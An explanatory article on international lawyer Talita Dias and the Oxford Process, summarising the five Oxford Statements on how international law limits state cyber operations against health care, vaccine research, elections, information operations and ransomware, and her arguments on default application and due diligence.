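# Talita Dias and the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace

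## What is the Oxford Process, and what was Talita Dias's part in it?

Talita Dias is an international lawyer at the University of Exeter who studies how the law between states applies to new technologies. She was a founding member of the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace, a series of expert workshops that the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) has run since May 2020. ELAC is part of the Blavatnik School of Government at the University of Oxford. Five of the workshops led to short texts, the Oxford Statements, on how existing international law limits cyber operations (the use of computers or networks to enter, disrupt, damage or manipulate systems, data or the people who use them). The statements cover health care, vaccine research, elections, information operations (campaigns to change what an audience believes or does) and ransomware (malicious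 software that locks data until the victim meets a demand). They record what the lawyers who signed them believe the law already requires, but they are not treaties and bind nobody. ELAC's *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, the October 2022 volume known as the Compendium, collects the five statements with workshop reports and background papers.

### The legal ideas

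States make international law by signing treaties and by consistently behaving in ways they accept as law. The unwritten rules that come from this behaviour are called customary international law. Consistent behaviour creates such a rule only if states believe that the law requires or permits the behaviour, a belief called opinio juris. Few treaties explicitly mention cyber operations, so lawyers mostly argue about how far older, more general rules apply to them.

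If agents of one state shut down a hospital's network in another, they may have breached the second state's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory and affairs. States dispute whether breaching sovereignty by cyber means is unlawful in itself, and the United Kingdom holds that it is not. The agents may also have broken the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide, such as its choice of government or how it runs its health service.

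If criminals did the same thing from the first state's territory without its help, that state may still be at fault for letting it happen. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, between the United Kingdom and Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. This kind of duty requires due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent or stop harm, and a state that took such care has complied even if the attack succeeded. It is also a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act. Human rights law contains further positive obligations, so the hospital's own state must take steps to protect patients' lives and health from outsiders. In wartime, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, specifically protects medical staff and facilities.

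### From hospital attacks to the first statement

In the spring of 2020, as COVID-19 spread, hackers disrupted the networks of the University Hospital in Brno and a psychiatric hospital in Kosmonosy, both in the Czech Republic. According to Temple Law School, governments condemned the attacks and asked experts what protection the law gave. Other cyber operations struck the World Health Organization, research institutes and drug manufacturers. The European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence against attackers on its territory, and twelve other countries supported the call. UN members already agreed that international law applies to cyberspace, but they had not agreed on how it applies.

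ELAC held its first workshop online on 18 and 19 May 2020, with the same two sessions each day for different participants. The first session dealt with attacks on health care, and participants returned to old disagreements about coercion. Some thought that coercion means forcing a state to do or not do something, which would leave out an attacker who cripples a health system and demands nothing. Others thought it was enough for the state to lose control of the system. A third group saw this wider reading as a workaround for people unwilling to admit that sovereignty is a rule. Dias and Antonio Coco, a lecturer at the University of Essex, opened the second session with a paper on due diligence.

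Whichever rule they started from, the participants agreed that states may not conduct cyber operations with serious consequences for essential medical services abroad. The organisers made that agreement the core of a seven-point statement and published it on 21 May, two days after the workshop. They hurried because Estonia, then president of the UN Security Council, had called an informal meeting on state behaviour in cyberspace for 22 May. They sent the statement to those taking part in the meeting.

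### How a workshop became a statement

ELAC describes five stages that every statement went through: a workshop, discussion, an emerging consensus, a brief text embodying it, and publication. Before each workshop, team members and outside experts wrote background papers. Afterwards, the team revised the draft with comments from participants, then invited them and the signatories of earlier statements to sign it. The team then posted the text on the international law blogs EJIL:Talk!, Opinio Juris and Just Security, and invited other international lawyers to add their names. The stages could overlap. For example, participants in the October 2020 workshop on elections already had a draft, and they debated whether its phrase "adverse consequences" was too broad or too narrow.

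Technical specialists also influenced the texts. At the vaccine workshop, a security expert explained that just entering a network that holds clinical trial data can force researchers to fail the trial, because no one can be sure the data are still sound. International lawyers had tended to assume that an intruder who only looks at data does not damage it. The second statement therefore opens with a warning about "seemingly minor intrusions".

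The Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the international law on cyber operations edited by Michael Schmitt, goes through the law rule by rule. The Oxford team instead began with a target or a technique and looked for conclusions that most lawyers could accept, which ELAC calls the "low-hanging fruit". Lawyers who disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule can sign the same statement about hospitals. But their disagreement remains unresolved, and it matters again when a case arises that the statement does not cover.

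| Statement | Workshop | Publication | Authors of the accompanying blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: health care | 18–19 May 2020 | 21 May 2020 | Akande, Hollis, Koh, O'Brien |
| Second: vaccine research | 31 July 2020 | 11 August 2020 | Akande, Coco, Dias, Hollis, Koh, O'Brien, van Benthem |
| Third: elections | 20 October 2020 | 28 October 2020 | Akande, Coco, Dias, Hollis, Koh, O'Brien, van Benthem |
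| Fourth: information operations | 13 April 2021 | 2 June 2021 | Akande, Coco, Dias, Hollis, O'Brien, van Benthem |
| Fifth: ransomware | 20 July 2021 | 4 October 2021 | Akande, Coco, Dias, Hollis, O'Brien, van Benthem |

Three more workshops produced reports but no statement. The one on 16 March 2021 was about attacks on software supply chains. It followed the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a routine update that thousands of organisations then installed. Participants broadly agreed that calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful if its means or effects break some other rule, but they still disagreed about what those other rules require. The other two workshops, both held before the Compendium appeared, examined due diligence and countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's breach.

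### Dias's part

Dapo Akande of Oxford, since elected a judge of the International Court of Justice, and Duncan Hollis of Temple University in Philadelphia convened the Process. A small core team worked with them on both the legal substance and the running of events. The team consisted of Dias, Coco, Harold Hongju Koh of Yale Law School, Priya Urs and Tsvetelina van Benthem of Oxford, and, in 2020 and 2021, James O'Brien and Nikhil Sud of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group.

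Dias had a background in international criminal law, the subject of her 2019 Oxford doctorate, and came to the Oxford Process through her work on due diligence. ELAC's *Talita Dias*, a biography with a list of publications, includes blog posts that she and Coco wrote in March 2020 on states' duties to prevent and halt the coronavirus outbreak. Two months later, they spoke on cyber operations at the first workshop. By October 2020 she was a postdoctoral research fellow at ELAC, and a year later she signed the fifth statement as a junior research fellow of Jesus College and research fellow of ELAC.

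Sources differ slightly on her role in founding the Process. EU Cyber Direct's *Talita Dias*, an author page on a European cyber diplomacy site, describes her as a founding member who co-authored the statements. Just Security's *Talita Dias* says she "co-founded" the Process. Authors usually supply their own biographies, and ELAC's own account names only Akande and Hollis as convenors, so "founding member" fits the evidence better. She presented at the first workshop. The blog post that introduced the first statement does not name her, but it was written before the posts began using the name "Oxford Process". That name appears in the second post, which she co-wrote.

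Dias's claim to co-authorship is sound for the second to fifth statements, although the bylines are on the posts that introduced them, and the statements themselves were issued in the name of everyone who signed. In the post on information operations, its six authors link themselves to the statement by writing that "we produced a Statement" with input from participants. Almost nothing in the published record shows who drafted which clause of any statement, so no particular sentence can safely be credited to Dias on this evidence alone.

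Her part in other work is clearer. As a postdoctoral fellow, she led ELAC's Cyber Due Diligence project, according to EU Cyber Direct. The University of Oxford's *Talita de Souza Dias*, a list of her events, lists her and Coco as organisers of the launch of the project's report on 19 October 2021, and as speakers there with Akande and Hollis. The International Law Association's *Oxford PIL Discussion Group Oxford process Int Law Protections in Cyberspace* (2020) announced a seminar on the Process by Dias and Coco for 29 October 2020, the day after the third statement appeared. In the notice for their talk, the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, they promised to explain the choice of applicable rules and the drafting of the texts. Hollis's curriculum vitae (2026) names her as one of the seven people behind the Compendium.

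### At the United Nations, March 2022

On 31 March 2022, Dias spoke for ELAC before the Open-ended Working Group, where all UN members discussed the security of information technology. The chair had asked how states and others could cooperate better on capacity-building, which usually means training and equipping countries that lack expertise. Dias answered in *ELAC Intervention* that capacity-building is partly a legal duty for states.

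Dias argued that "lack of capacity is no excuse for inaction". Due diligence requires a state to do only what it can, so a government with no cyber specialists might otherwise seem to owe almost nothing, and might even gain by staying ignorant. In her view, each duty of care includes a duty to set up the minimum government machinery needed to carry it out, as does the duty to protect human rights. She and Coco had made this point in their background paper for the first workshop, where they argued that a state must succeed in setting up this machinery but need only make reasonable efforts beyond that.

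She then said that states should first learn how their existing obligations apply to information technology, and she offered ELAC's help, citing the workshops and the courses it had tailored for the Organization of American States. States also needed basic security regulations, computer emergency response teams, and open channels to other governments. She added that companies, too, should exercise due diligence over the effects of their services on human rights. Her proposals were modest, but they rested on a more ambitious legal claim, since many governments regard capacity-building as aid that a state may give or accept as it chooses.

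### Funding and independence

Microsoft and the Government of Japan paid for ELAC's work on international law and cyber operations. ELAC acknowledges this at the front of the Compendium, with a disclaimer that the views in its papers "do not necessarily reflect those of the sponsors". Elsewhere in the volume, ELAC calls the Process both neutral and "an academic effort with government and industry support". The disclaimer spares the sponsors responsibility for the papers' views, but it does not address the worry that sponsors with an interest in the law might influence the lawyers' conclusions.

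Representatives of both sponsors spoke at the workshops. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, briefed the supply-chain workshop on SolarWinds and on a breach of Microsoft's Exchange servers. He argued that tampering with a software vendor's update process should always violate international law, at least where the vendor has customers abroad. That rule would plainly suit Microsoft. Gary Corn of American University, a discussant, replied that such attacks are a method and that lawyers must judge each operation separately. The workshop's points of agreement do not include Burt's rule. Tomohiro Mikanagi of Japan's foreign ministry helped open the May 2020 workshop and proposed there that states should have to notify one another of serious cyber threats coming from their territory, but the first statement does not include this duty.

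These two cases are evidence against the suspicion that the sponsors dictated conclusions. They are weaker evidence on whether the sponsors influenced the choice of topics and speakers, which a funder can do without asking for particular wording.

### After 2022

ELAC promised in the Compendium that the team would keep clarifying the law, supporting international negotiations and training officials. There has been no sixth statement. ELAC's web page *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* still lists Dias as one of six team members and Microsoft as the only partner, but it mentions no workshop or publication later than the Compendium.

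Dias moved to Chatham House, the London policy institute, as senior research fellow in its International Law Programme, and for a time kept her fellowship at ELAC. She then led policy and government relations at Partnership on AI, a non-profit. During that period she was also a senior fellow at NATO's cyber defence centre, according to RUSI's *Talita Dias*. By April 2026 she was a Senior Research Fellow at Exeter, as Exeter Law School's *Human Rights Risks of Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows.

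Her project there follows up on the first Oxford Statement's request that states consider its rules when they write their national positions. These are governments' published views on how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the University of Exeter's *Major new study will empower African nations to harness international law*, 37 states have published one, and Kenya is the only African state among them. Dias leads the work with the African Union to help more of its members write theirs, through a workshop in Addis Ababa, simulation exercises and comments on drafts. The project builds on a handbook for governments that she wrote with Ágnes Kasper and Kubo Mačák. Japan's foreign ministry supported the handbook as well. Mačák had given the opening paper at the May 2020 workshop, when he was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross.

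## What do the five statements say states must and must not do?

The lawyers who signed the Oxford Statements agreed on what states must and must not do, but often disagreed about which rules impose those duties. Duncan Hollis told Temple Law that lawyers readily agreed that "You can't hack hospitals" but constantly fought about why. He and Dapo Akande found that they could get wider agreement by asking what the law prohibits, permits or requires, without asking why. ELAC's *Behind the scenes*, the team's own description of the project, says more cautiously that the statements set out forbidden and required conduct "without necessarily spelling out their specific legal basis".

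The signatories usually name the legal basis where they agree on it. They cite human rights law for a state's duties to people within its jurisdiction, and international humanitarian law for conduct in war. Most of the omissions concern what states owe one another in peacetime, which lawyers disagree about. In the first three statements, the signatories address those duties by describing a harmful result and forbidding states to cause it.

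### Health care

The first statement, ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations*, has seven points. The main prohibition is point 2, which forbids states to conduct cyber operations with "serious adverse consequences" for another country's essential medical services. The test is the operation's result, whatever the state's motive, so malware that crippled a foreign hospital would count even if the state had aimed it at something else.

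The signatories did not define "serious", but the attack on the University Hospital in Brno gives an idea of what they had in mind. The hospital postponed urgent operations, sent new acute patients elsewhere and reported coronavirus tests several days late, according to a background paper that ELAC reprinted in the Compendium. Those effects would plausibly be serious enough. But point 2 binds only states, and nobody had accused a state of the attack when the paper was written in May 2020.

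Point 4 covers operations that others carry out from a state's territory, or from infrastructure under its jurisdiction or control. If the state "is or should be aware" of an operation that "will produce adverse consequences" for health-care facilities abroad, it must take all feasible measures to prevent or stop the operation and to limit the harm.

Point 4 omits the word "serious". Read literally, it requires a state to try to stop criminals from doing minor damage to a foreign clinic, although point 2 would not forbid the state's own agents from doing the same damage. The Tallinn Manual sets a higher threshold, limiting this duty to operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Point 4's lower threshold may be deliberate, since a duty to do what is feasible is less demanding than a flat prohibition.

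Under point 3, states must respect and ensure the rights to life and health of everyone within their jurisdiction, and must keep others from interfering with those rights by cyber means. This mainly protects patients against neglect by their own government. Participants in the May 2020 workshop saw the limits of jurisdiction as the main obstacle to extending such duties to people in other countries.

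On the text alone, a hospital has more protection from hackers in war than in peace. Under point 5, the parties to an armed conflict, including armed groups, must not disrupt health-care facilities at all. They must also take feasible precautions against incidental harm and help the facilities to function. Under point 6, attacks on medical facilities are international crimes if they meet the existing definition of, for example, a war crime or a crime against humanity. This point concerns individuals as well as states.

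### Vaccine research

Less than three months later, the signatories of the second statement lowered the threshold. Point 2 of the text, which ELAC published in August 2020, prohibits state operations with "significant adverse or harmful consequences" for work on a COVID-19 vaccine, from the first research to distribution. "Significant" ordinarily means less than "serious". The signatories also counted damage to research data or their usefulness as harm, along with significant costs for repairs, shutdowns or related preventive work. A test designed for hospitals might not cover either kind of harm. An operation can therefore be unlawful because of the costs it causes, even if it destroys nothing.

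At the workshop, Douglas Wilson, a legal director at the British intelligence agency GCHQ speaking in a personal capacity, asked whether vaccine research counts as providing an essential service. The signatories answer in their preamble that vaccine research, manufacture and distribution are "essential medical services" and part of states' critical infrastructure. They concede that the details of how the law applies still "require fleshing out".

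Point 5 requires states to take all feasible measures against malicious operations on vaccine data or technology that they "know or should have known" come from their territory, and it sets no minimum level of harm. Point 3 forbids disrupting vaccine facilities "in any way" in armed conflict. Point 7, which has little to do with hacking, requires states during a pandemic to ensure that vaccines are affordable and fairly distributed, and to help other countries get them. Unlike the first statement, the second has no clause on international crimes.

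### Elections

The third statement, ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections Against Foreign Electoral Interference*, is the most detailed of the five. The workshop had one session on attacks on election infrastructure and another on influence operations such as disinformation, and the statement covers both. Its definition of electoral processes includes referendums and has three parts: balloting, verifying the results and informing voters. The last part is very broad, covering public and private systems that carry information about candidates or parties, "of whatever origin".

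The threshold is "adverse consequences", without "serious" or "significant". These include anything that undermines "public confidence in the official results or the process itself". If a state's hackers enter another country's voter register, change nothing and let the news get out, the doubt they create is enough to meet the threshold.

The same words could cover conduct that the signatories probably did not mean to forbid. For example, a foreign state broadcaster that truthfully reports ballot-stuffing on its website also undermines confidence in the result. The statement requires states to respect freedom of expression, but it does not define "cyber operation" or make an exception for true information. The broadcaster example is an inference from the wording, but it suggests that the prohibition is too broad.

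States may not conduct, authorise or endorse such operations, or assist operations they know will probably have adverse consequences. They must also act against operations from their territory that "may have" such consequences, for example by investigating and prosecuting those responsible, stopping the spread of misleading information or cooperating with the target state. Each state must also protect its own elections, which may require backup systems and new legislation. No clause covers armed conflict or international crimes.

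| Statement | What a state may not do to other states | When it must act against operations from its territory | Clause on armed conflict | Clause on crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cause "serious adverse consequences" for essential medical services | When it is or should be aware of an operation that "will produce adverse consequences" | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Cause "significant adverse or harmful consequences" for COVID-19 vaccine work | When it knows or should have known of a malicious operation | Yes | No |
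| Third | Cause "adverse consequences" for elections | When it is or should be aware of an operation that "may have adverse consequences" | No | No |
| Fourth | Violate sovereignty and non-intervention through information operations | No such clause | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth | Use ransomware to violate sovereignty or non-intervention, to threaten or use force, or to disrupt certain services | When it knows or should know of an operation "contrary to the rights of other states" | Yes | Yes |

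The change from "will" to "may" affects when a state must act. Under the wording of the first statement, a government that learns of a possible attack on a foreign hospital could wait until harm looked certain. If the target were an election, it would have to act once there was a risk of harm.

### Information operations and ransomware

The fourth and fifth statements are about techniques, and in both the signatories returned to the disputed rules. The fourth, ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* of June 2021, tells states to refrain from information operations "when they would violate the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention", but does not specify which operations would. Two lawyers can both sign it without agreeing on what states may do, because one who considers sovereignty a binding rule will find many such operations, while one who follows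 the British view will look only for coercion.

The statement defines information operations as any use of digital resources to change or reinforce an audience's attitudes or behaviour, which would include an honest public health campaign. A ban on all such operations with adverse consequences would have covered a good deal of ordinary persuasion, so a narrower rule was probably hard to avoid.

The rest of the fourth statement is more definite. States may not spread propaganda for war or incite discrimination, hostility or violence through national, racial or religious hatred. They may not violate the rights of people within their jurisdiction, and when they regulate information operations they must not unduly restrict free expression. In armed conflict, they may not encourage violations of humanitarian law. The statement also has a clause on crimes, which mentions direct and public incitement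 to genocide.

The fourth statement has no clause on operations that leave a state's territory, although ELAC refers in the Compendium to due diligence provisions in each of the five statements. Its nearest equivalents are points 3 and 5. Point 3 forbids states to allow war propaganda and incitement within their jurisdiction and requires them to outlaw both, so a government could not ignore a company on its soil that was inciting violence in another country. Point 5 requires states to protect people within their jurisdiction from information operations by other states and private groups.

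This leaves a gap if the company spreads lies about vaccines in a neighbouring country without inciting anyone to hatred or violence. Point 3 does not cover the lies, and the duty in point 5 falls on the neighbour. ELAC's description is accurate if "due diligence" includes a state's duty to protect its own population, but not if the term means a general duty to stop harm to other states. Point 10 preserves any other rules that might fill the gap but does not list them.

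The fifth statement, ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* of October 2021, combines the two approaches. Point 2 forbids states to conduct or assist ransomware operations that violate sovereignty or non-intervention, or that amount to an unlawful threat or use of force. It adds that "in particular" states must refrain from ransomware operations that aim at or result in disruption to electoral systems, health care, electric grids, water distribution or nuclear power plants. A government can apply the ban to those five targets without resolving the disputed rules, but the answer for other targets, such as schools, still depends on those rules, even though the preamble names education among the critical infrastructure that ransomware has disrupted.

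Point 4 repeats the duty over territory in words close to the Corfu Channel judgment. States must take feasible measures to stop ransomware operations that infringe other states' rights, even when only part of an operation comes from their territory. They must also protect the human rights of people at home from ransomware. The suggested measures include suppressing ransom payments as far as possible.

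### An example: copying vaccine data

Suppose that a state's agents break into a foreign database of vaccine trial results, copy the files and leave. The case is realistic. *Safeguarding Vaccine Research* (Akande, Coco and colleagues, 2020) recalled that the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada had just accused Russian intelligence services of targeting vaccine development to steal information.

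Intruders who only want to copy data from a vaccine trial may damage them by accident on their way in or out, which can ruin the trial. Security specialists distinguish between the confidentiality of data, their integrity (whether they are accurate and complete) and their availability. Confidentiality mattered less to Oxford's vaccine researchers because they meant to share their work, but regulators rely on trial data when they decide whether to approve a vaccine. Graham Ingram, the university's chief information security officer, explained that damage to the integrity of those data could have delayed approval or cast doubt on the findings.

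According to ELAC's report, the workshop participants disagreed about which cyber operations against vaccine research should be unlawful. Some wanted legal "no-fly" zones, in which any such operation would be unlawful whatever its effect. Others thought that careful espionage might do some good if it sped up vaccine development. Their opponents replied that nobody can get past a system's defences without altering the system in some way, which can cause damage.

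The second statement does not prohibit every intrusion into vaccine research systems. If a state's agents break into a database of trial results, point 1 applies, since it covers vaccine networks and data and singles out trial results. Whether the state has broken the law then depends mostly on point 2. If the researchers discover the break-in, suspend the trial and rebuild their systems, the agents have impaired the use of the data and imposed significant costs, so their state has broken the law. If nobody notices and the trial finishes on time, the vaccine work is unaffected and point 2 does not seem to apply. The legality of the same break-in would therefore depend on whether the victim detected it. ELAC later wrote in the Compendium that the statement treats entry as harmful in itself, but only the preamble comes close to this, with its warning about what minor intrusions "can" do.

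The remaining points add less:

- Point 3 would matter only in an armed conflict, when the agents' state could not disrupt vaccine facilities in any way.
- Point 4 refers to "comprehensive protection" in peacetime but names no rule that would settle the case.
- Point 5 may bind a third country if the agents worked through servers there. If it should have known, it would have to take feasible measures against a malicious intrusion, even one too harmless to break point 2.
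- Point 6 requires the researchers' own state to protect their work.
- Point 7, on access to vaccines, has no bearing on the break-in.

In their background paper for the workshop, Dias, Coco and van Benthem noted that it is disputed whether espionage is unlawful in itself. They concluded that accessing or stealing vaccine data "might violate" the right to privacy and more general principles, depending on the circumstances.

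### Is it enough to agree on outcomes?

Outside scholars appear to have published little or no criticism of the outcome-first method, so the case against it has to rest on doubts that participants raised in the workshops and on the wording of the statements.

Without a legal basis, it is hard to tell where a threshold lies. Lawyers normally work out what a word like "serious" means from the purpose of its rule and from earlier cases under that rule. "Serious adverse consequences" belongs to no single rule, so two signatories may have different thresholds in mind. At the first workshop, Harriet Moynihan of Chatham House pointed out that it is hard for states to be bound by an obligation whose content is unclear. After the second workshop, ELAC listed the meaning of "harm" among the matters that needed more work.

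Remedies raise a similar problem. Dias and Coco told the first workshop that the legal consequences of failing to exercise due diligence vary from rule to rule. If a state violates another's sovereignty, it is immediately responsible for an unlawful act, and the victim may consider countermeasures. According to the vaccine background paper, under the no-harm principle, which requires states to prevent significant harm across borders, the state first owes redress and becomes responsible for an unlawful act only if it fails to provide it. A victim cannot tell from point 4 of the first statement which of these applies.

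Harold Hongju Koh gave the best reply when he closed the first workshop. He argued that states broadly accept that the law requires responsible behaviour but get stuck in separate "silos" over the source and content of the rule. Agreeing on outcomes lets them avoid that dispute. If a government proposes to shut down a foreign hospital's network, a ministry lawyer can say no without first deciding whether sovereignty is a rule. That answer is most of what someone who has to approve or refuse an operation needs from the law.

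The reply works well for hospitals, partly because, as participants noted, nobody tries to justify attacking them. It works less well where governments want some freedom to act themselves. Van Benthem and Radu (2025), in *Responding to Ransomware Within the Boundaries of International Law*, suggest that some states may read sovereignty narrowly because they want to disrupt ransomware gangs on foreign servers. They also found that governments, in their published positions, still use ransomware to illustrate general rules. The Czech Republic, for instance, cites it as an example of a breach of sovereignty.

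In the vaccine case, the result could depend on the missing rule on sovereignty. France holds that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems violates its sovereignty. If the stolen files were in Paris, France could probably call the copying unlawful and consider countermeasures, even if the trial was unharmed. If they were in Oxford, the British government would need to show a breach of another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention, and secret copying does not obviously coerce anyone.

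## Which legal arguments behind the statements did Dias help to write?

Dias helped to write two arguments that supply rules missing from the Oxford Statements. The signatories could leave out disputed rules, but a government that accuses another state of breaking the law has to name the rule it broke. With Dapo Akande and Antonio Coco, Dias argued that existing international law applies to cyber operations by default, so nobody has to prove that states accepted each rule again for computers. With Coco, she argued that states already have several separate duties to prevent and stop cyber harm, even if no single rule of "cyber due diligence" exists. The second argument depends on the first because two of the duties come from cases about sea mines and factory fumes.

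### Does old law apply to new technology?

Akande, Coco and Dias first made the default-application argument in a January 2021 blog post, "Old Habits Die Hard", which ELAC later placed at the front of the Compendium. *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* (Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias, 2022; Dias uses her full surname in academic articles) gave the full version a year later, in response to governments that accept international law online in general but resist particular rules. Russia and China, for instance, had questioned whether humanitarian law should apply, arguing that it could militarise cyberspace.

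The three authors start from the idea that a rule has only the limits that states gave it. For example, a state may not arrest another state's serving head, wherever and however the arrest happens, and nobody may direct attacks against civilians in war, whatever the weapon. Some rules are narrower, such as freedom of navigation on the high seas, which does not extend to a state's territorial waters, but that limit is clear from the practice that created the rule. Anyone who thinks that a general rule does not cover computer networks must therefore show that states made an exception.

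Governments that want special rules for cyberspace often call it a "domain", like land, sea, air and outer space. Dias and her co-authors reply that lawyers took this idea from armed conflict, where it helps to organise the rules and has never stopped the general ones from applying. They also doubt that cyberspace is a place. William Gibson, whose novels linked the word to computers, called it "evocative and essentially meaningless". Cyberspace consists of cables, machines, data and people, and the people can suffer real losses even when an intruder only copies information.

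Their best precedent is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges accepted that these weapons differ in kind from conventional arms and that most humanitarian law predates them, but held that the law applied to them anyway. The opinion strongly supports applying humanitarian law to cyber operations, but is weaker support for carrying over every other customary rule, because the judges relied partly on the humanitarian character of the principles at issue.

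Akande and colleagues offer lawyers two ways to get from the general rule to a particular case. One is to interpret the customary rule, much as courts interpret a treaty. A war crimes tribunal did this when it found that commanders' responsibility for their subordinates covers civil wars as well as wars between states. The other is to deduce a specific rule from a general one. On this view, practice and opinio juris about computers confirm the result, and less of either is needed than for a wholly new rule. Akande and colleagues concede that states may have to adjust details for the speed and reach of digital networks.

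### Israel's objection

Schondorf (2020), in *Israel’s perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues*, had argued the opposite a month before the blog post. Then Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, he was speaking at the US Naval War College. Israel accepts that international law applies to cyberspace, but Schondorf said that it "cannot be automatically presumed" that a customary rule from the physical world also applies there. For a rule to carry over, he said, the older practice must be closely related to the cyber activity, and the opinio juris behind it must not be specific to one domain.

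Schondorf thought maritime blockade fails both tests because states developed its rules only for the sea. The law of neutrality is harder to assess because its rules differ between land, sea and air. A country at war may not move troops across a neutral state's land, but its warships may be able to pass through that state's territorial waters, and each neutral state decides on access to its own airspace. He therefore thought it unclear what the rule should be for data crossing a neutral country's network.

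Akande and colleagues can accept the blockade example because a rule made only for the sea already contains its own limit. They disagree with Israel about the burden of proof. They would make a government that wants an exception prove it, whereas Israel would make a government that relies on the rule prove that it extends to cyber operations. They acknowledge that most states had said nothing, which makes this difference matter a great deal. Silence leaves the old rule in force under their approach but may leave no rule at all under Israel's.

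Two scholars have criticised the method. Pomson (2023), in *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, argues that customary rules cannot be interpreted, so lawyers must go back to the practice that states accepted as law. Under this approach, an earlier case counts only if no significant feature distinguishes it from the cyber activity. The Corfu Channel rule would be hard to apply under that test, because a lawyer would have to decide whether a minefield in a narrow strait resembles a rented server in a private data centre, and the general wording of the judgment would not settle the matter.

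In *Cyber operations and the application of rights inherent in sovereignty*, Kenny (2021), then a doctoral student at Oxford, recalled how states had extended sovereignty before. They gave each country complete sovereignty over its airspace, allowed foreign ships innocent passage through territorial waters, and excluded sovereignty from outer space. Nobody could have deduced all three results from one principle. He concluded that states must also agree on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty, which is far more than tying up "loose ends". His post also contains one of the few outside criticisms of the Oxford Statements. He called sovereignty "the elephant in the room" and doubted that the statements could make significant progress without addressing it.

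Kenny's history weakens the claim that the remaining questions are small more than it weakens the claim that old law applies. A default rule can establish that sovereignty matters online without establishing whether copying a file violates it. The default-application argument therefore cannot settle the vaccine data case, on which France and the United Kingdom would probably disagree.

### Can a binding rule also be a "voluntary norm"?

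In 2015, a UN group of government experts listed "voluntary, non-binding" norms for state behaviour online. Under one of them, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyber operations that break international law. This closely resembles the Corfu Channel rule. The United Kingdom took the "non-binding" label as a sign that there was not yet enough state practice for a binding rule on due diligence in cyberspace, and Schondorf saw "wisdom" in the experts' choice to list it as a norm.

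Akande and colleagues answer that governments can repeat a legal duty in a policy document without cancelling it. Under another norm on the same list, a state should not support cyber activity that damages critical infrastructure "contrary to its obligations under international law". If listing a duty made it optional, states could ignore the very obligations this norm refers to. The list also includes full respect for human rights, which no government regards as legally voluntary. In 2021, all UN members agreed that the norms "do not replace or alter States' obligations or rights under international law".

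This reply shows that the label cannot abolish an existing rule, but not that the rule already applied to cyber operations. The British argument treats the label as evidence of what states believed in 2015, which has some weight if custom depends on belief. Overcoming that evidence requires the argument from default application.

### The patchwork of duties

Coco and Dias turned their paper for the first workshop into *Cyber Due Diligence*, an article for the *European Journal of International Law* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021). They argue that due diligence is a standard of care contained in several different rules. They therefore think it is wrong to ask whether states have agreed to a single rule called "cyber due diligence", the question on which the debate had become stuck. A government that denies the existence of one general rule may still have duties under the others. The Government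 of Japan funded the research, and Japan is also among the states they cite in support.

They describe four sets of duties. The table gives their account of each, with the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law representing the fourth set.

| Duty | Source | Trigger | Required knowledge | Limits | When the state is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel rule | Custom; 1949 judgment | An act contrary to another state's rights that starts in or passes through the territory | The state knows or should know of a serious risk | Capacity; human rights law | When the act happens and the state has not taken reasonable care |
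| No-harm principle | Custom; Trail Smelter award of 1941 | Significant harm across a border, or a risk of it, even from lawful activity | The state knows or should know of the risk, including a small chance of disaster | Capacity; other international obligations | When the state fails to redress the harm |
| Protection of human rights | Human rights treaties | A threat from any source to people within the state's jurisdiction | The threat is reasonably foreseeable, and the state must look for information | Jurisdiction; capacity; no disproportionate burden | When the state fails to take reasonable measures, even if no harm follows |
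| Respect for humanitarian law | Geneva Conventions; custom | Violations by those whom the state controls or can influence | The violation is known or foreseeable | Capacity and influence | When a violation happens and the state has not done what it could |

The Corfu Channel case arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The judges held that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned the ships. Coco and Dias read the rule from this case more broadly than the Tallinn Manual does. They drop the Manual's requirement of serious consequences, which they think its experts borrowed from the no-harm principle. An act need only be contrary to another state's rights, which would still exclude a trivial nuisance such as the brief defacement of an unimportant government website. Their reading fits point 4 of the first Oxford Statement, although nothing shows that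 either of them drafted it.

The Manual's experts also limited the duty to operations that are under way or imminent. Coco and Dias argue that it should begin once a state knows or should know of a serious risk, even if the attack is still far off. They rely on the later case law on genocide, in which the duty to prevent begins with knowledge of the risk. A state breaches the Corfu Channel rule only if the harmful act then takes place, so a careless government may escape responsibility because the attack happens not to occur.

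The no-harm principle comes from a dispute over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. It can apply even if nobody has broken a rule, which makes it attractive when lawyers disagree about sovereignty. The harm must be "significant", which the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The second Oxford Statement uses the same word for harm to vaccine research, so the Commission's definition may help to establish how much harm is required, though the signatories do not refer to it.

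Coco and Dias suggest that disinformation during elections or health crises could cause such harm. That would help to fill the fourth statement's gap on lies spread from one country into another. But this is the least secure part of the patchwork, because most of the modern law on the principle concerns the environment and the Commission limited its draft articles to physical harm. Coco and Dias point out that it did so to keep the project manageable. The principle may therefore still cover other kinds of harm, but this doesn't prove that states accept it for false information.

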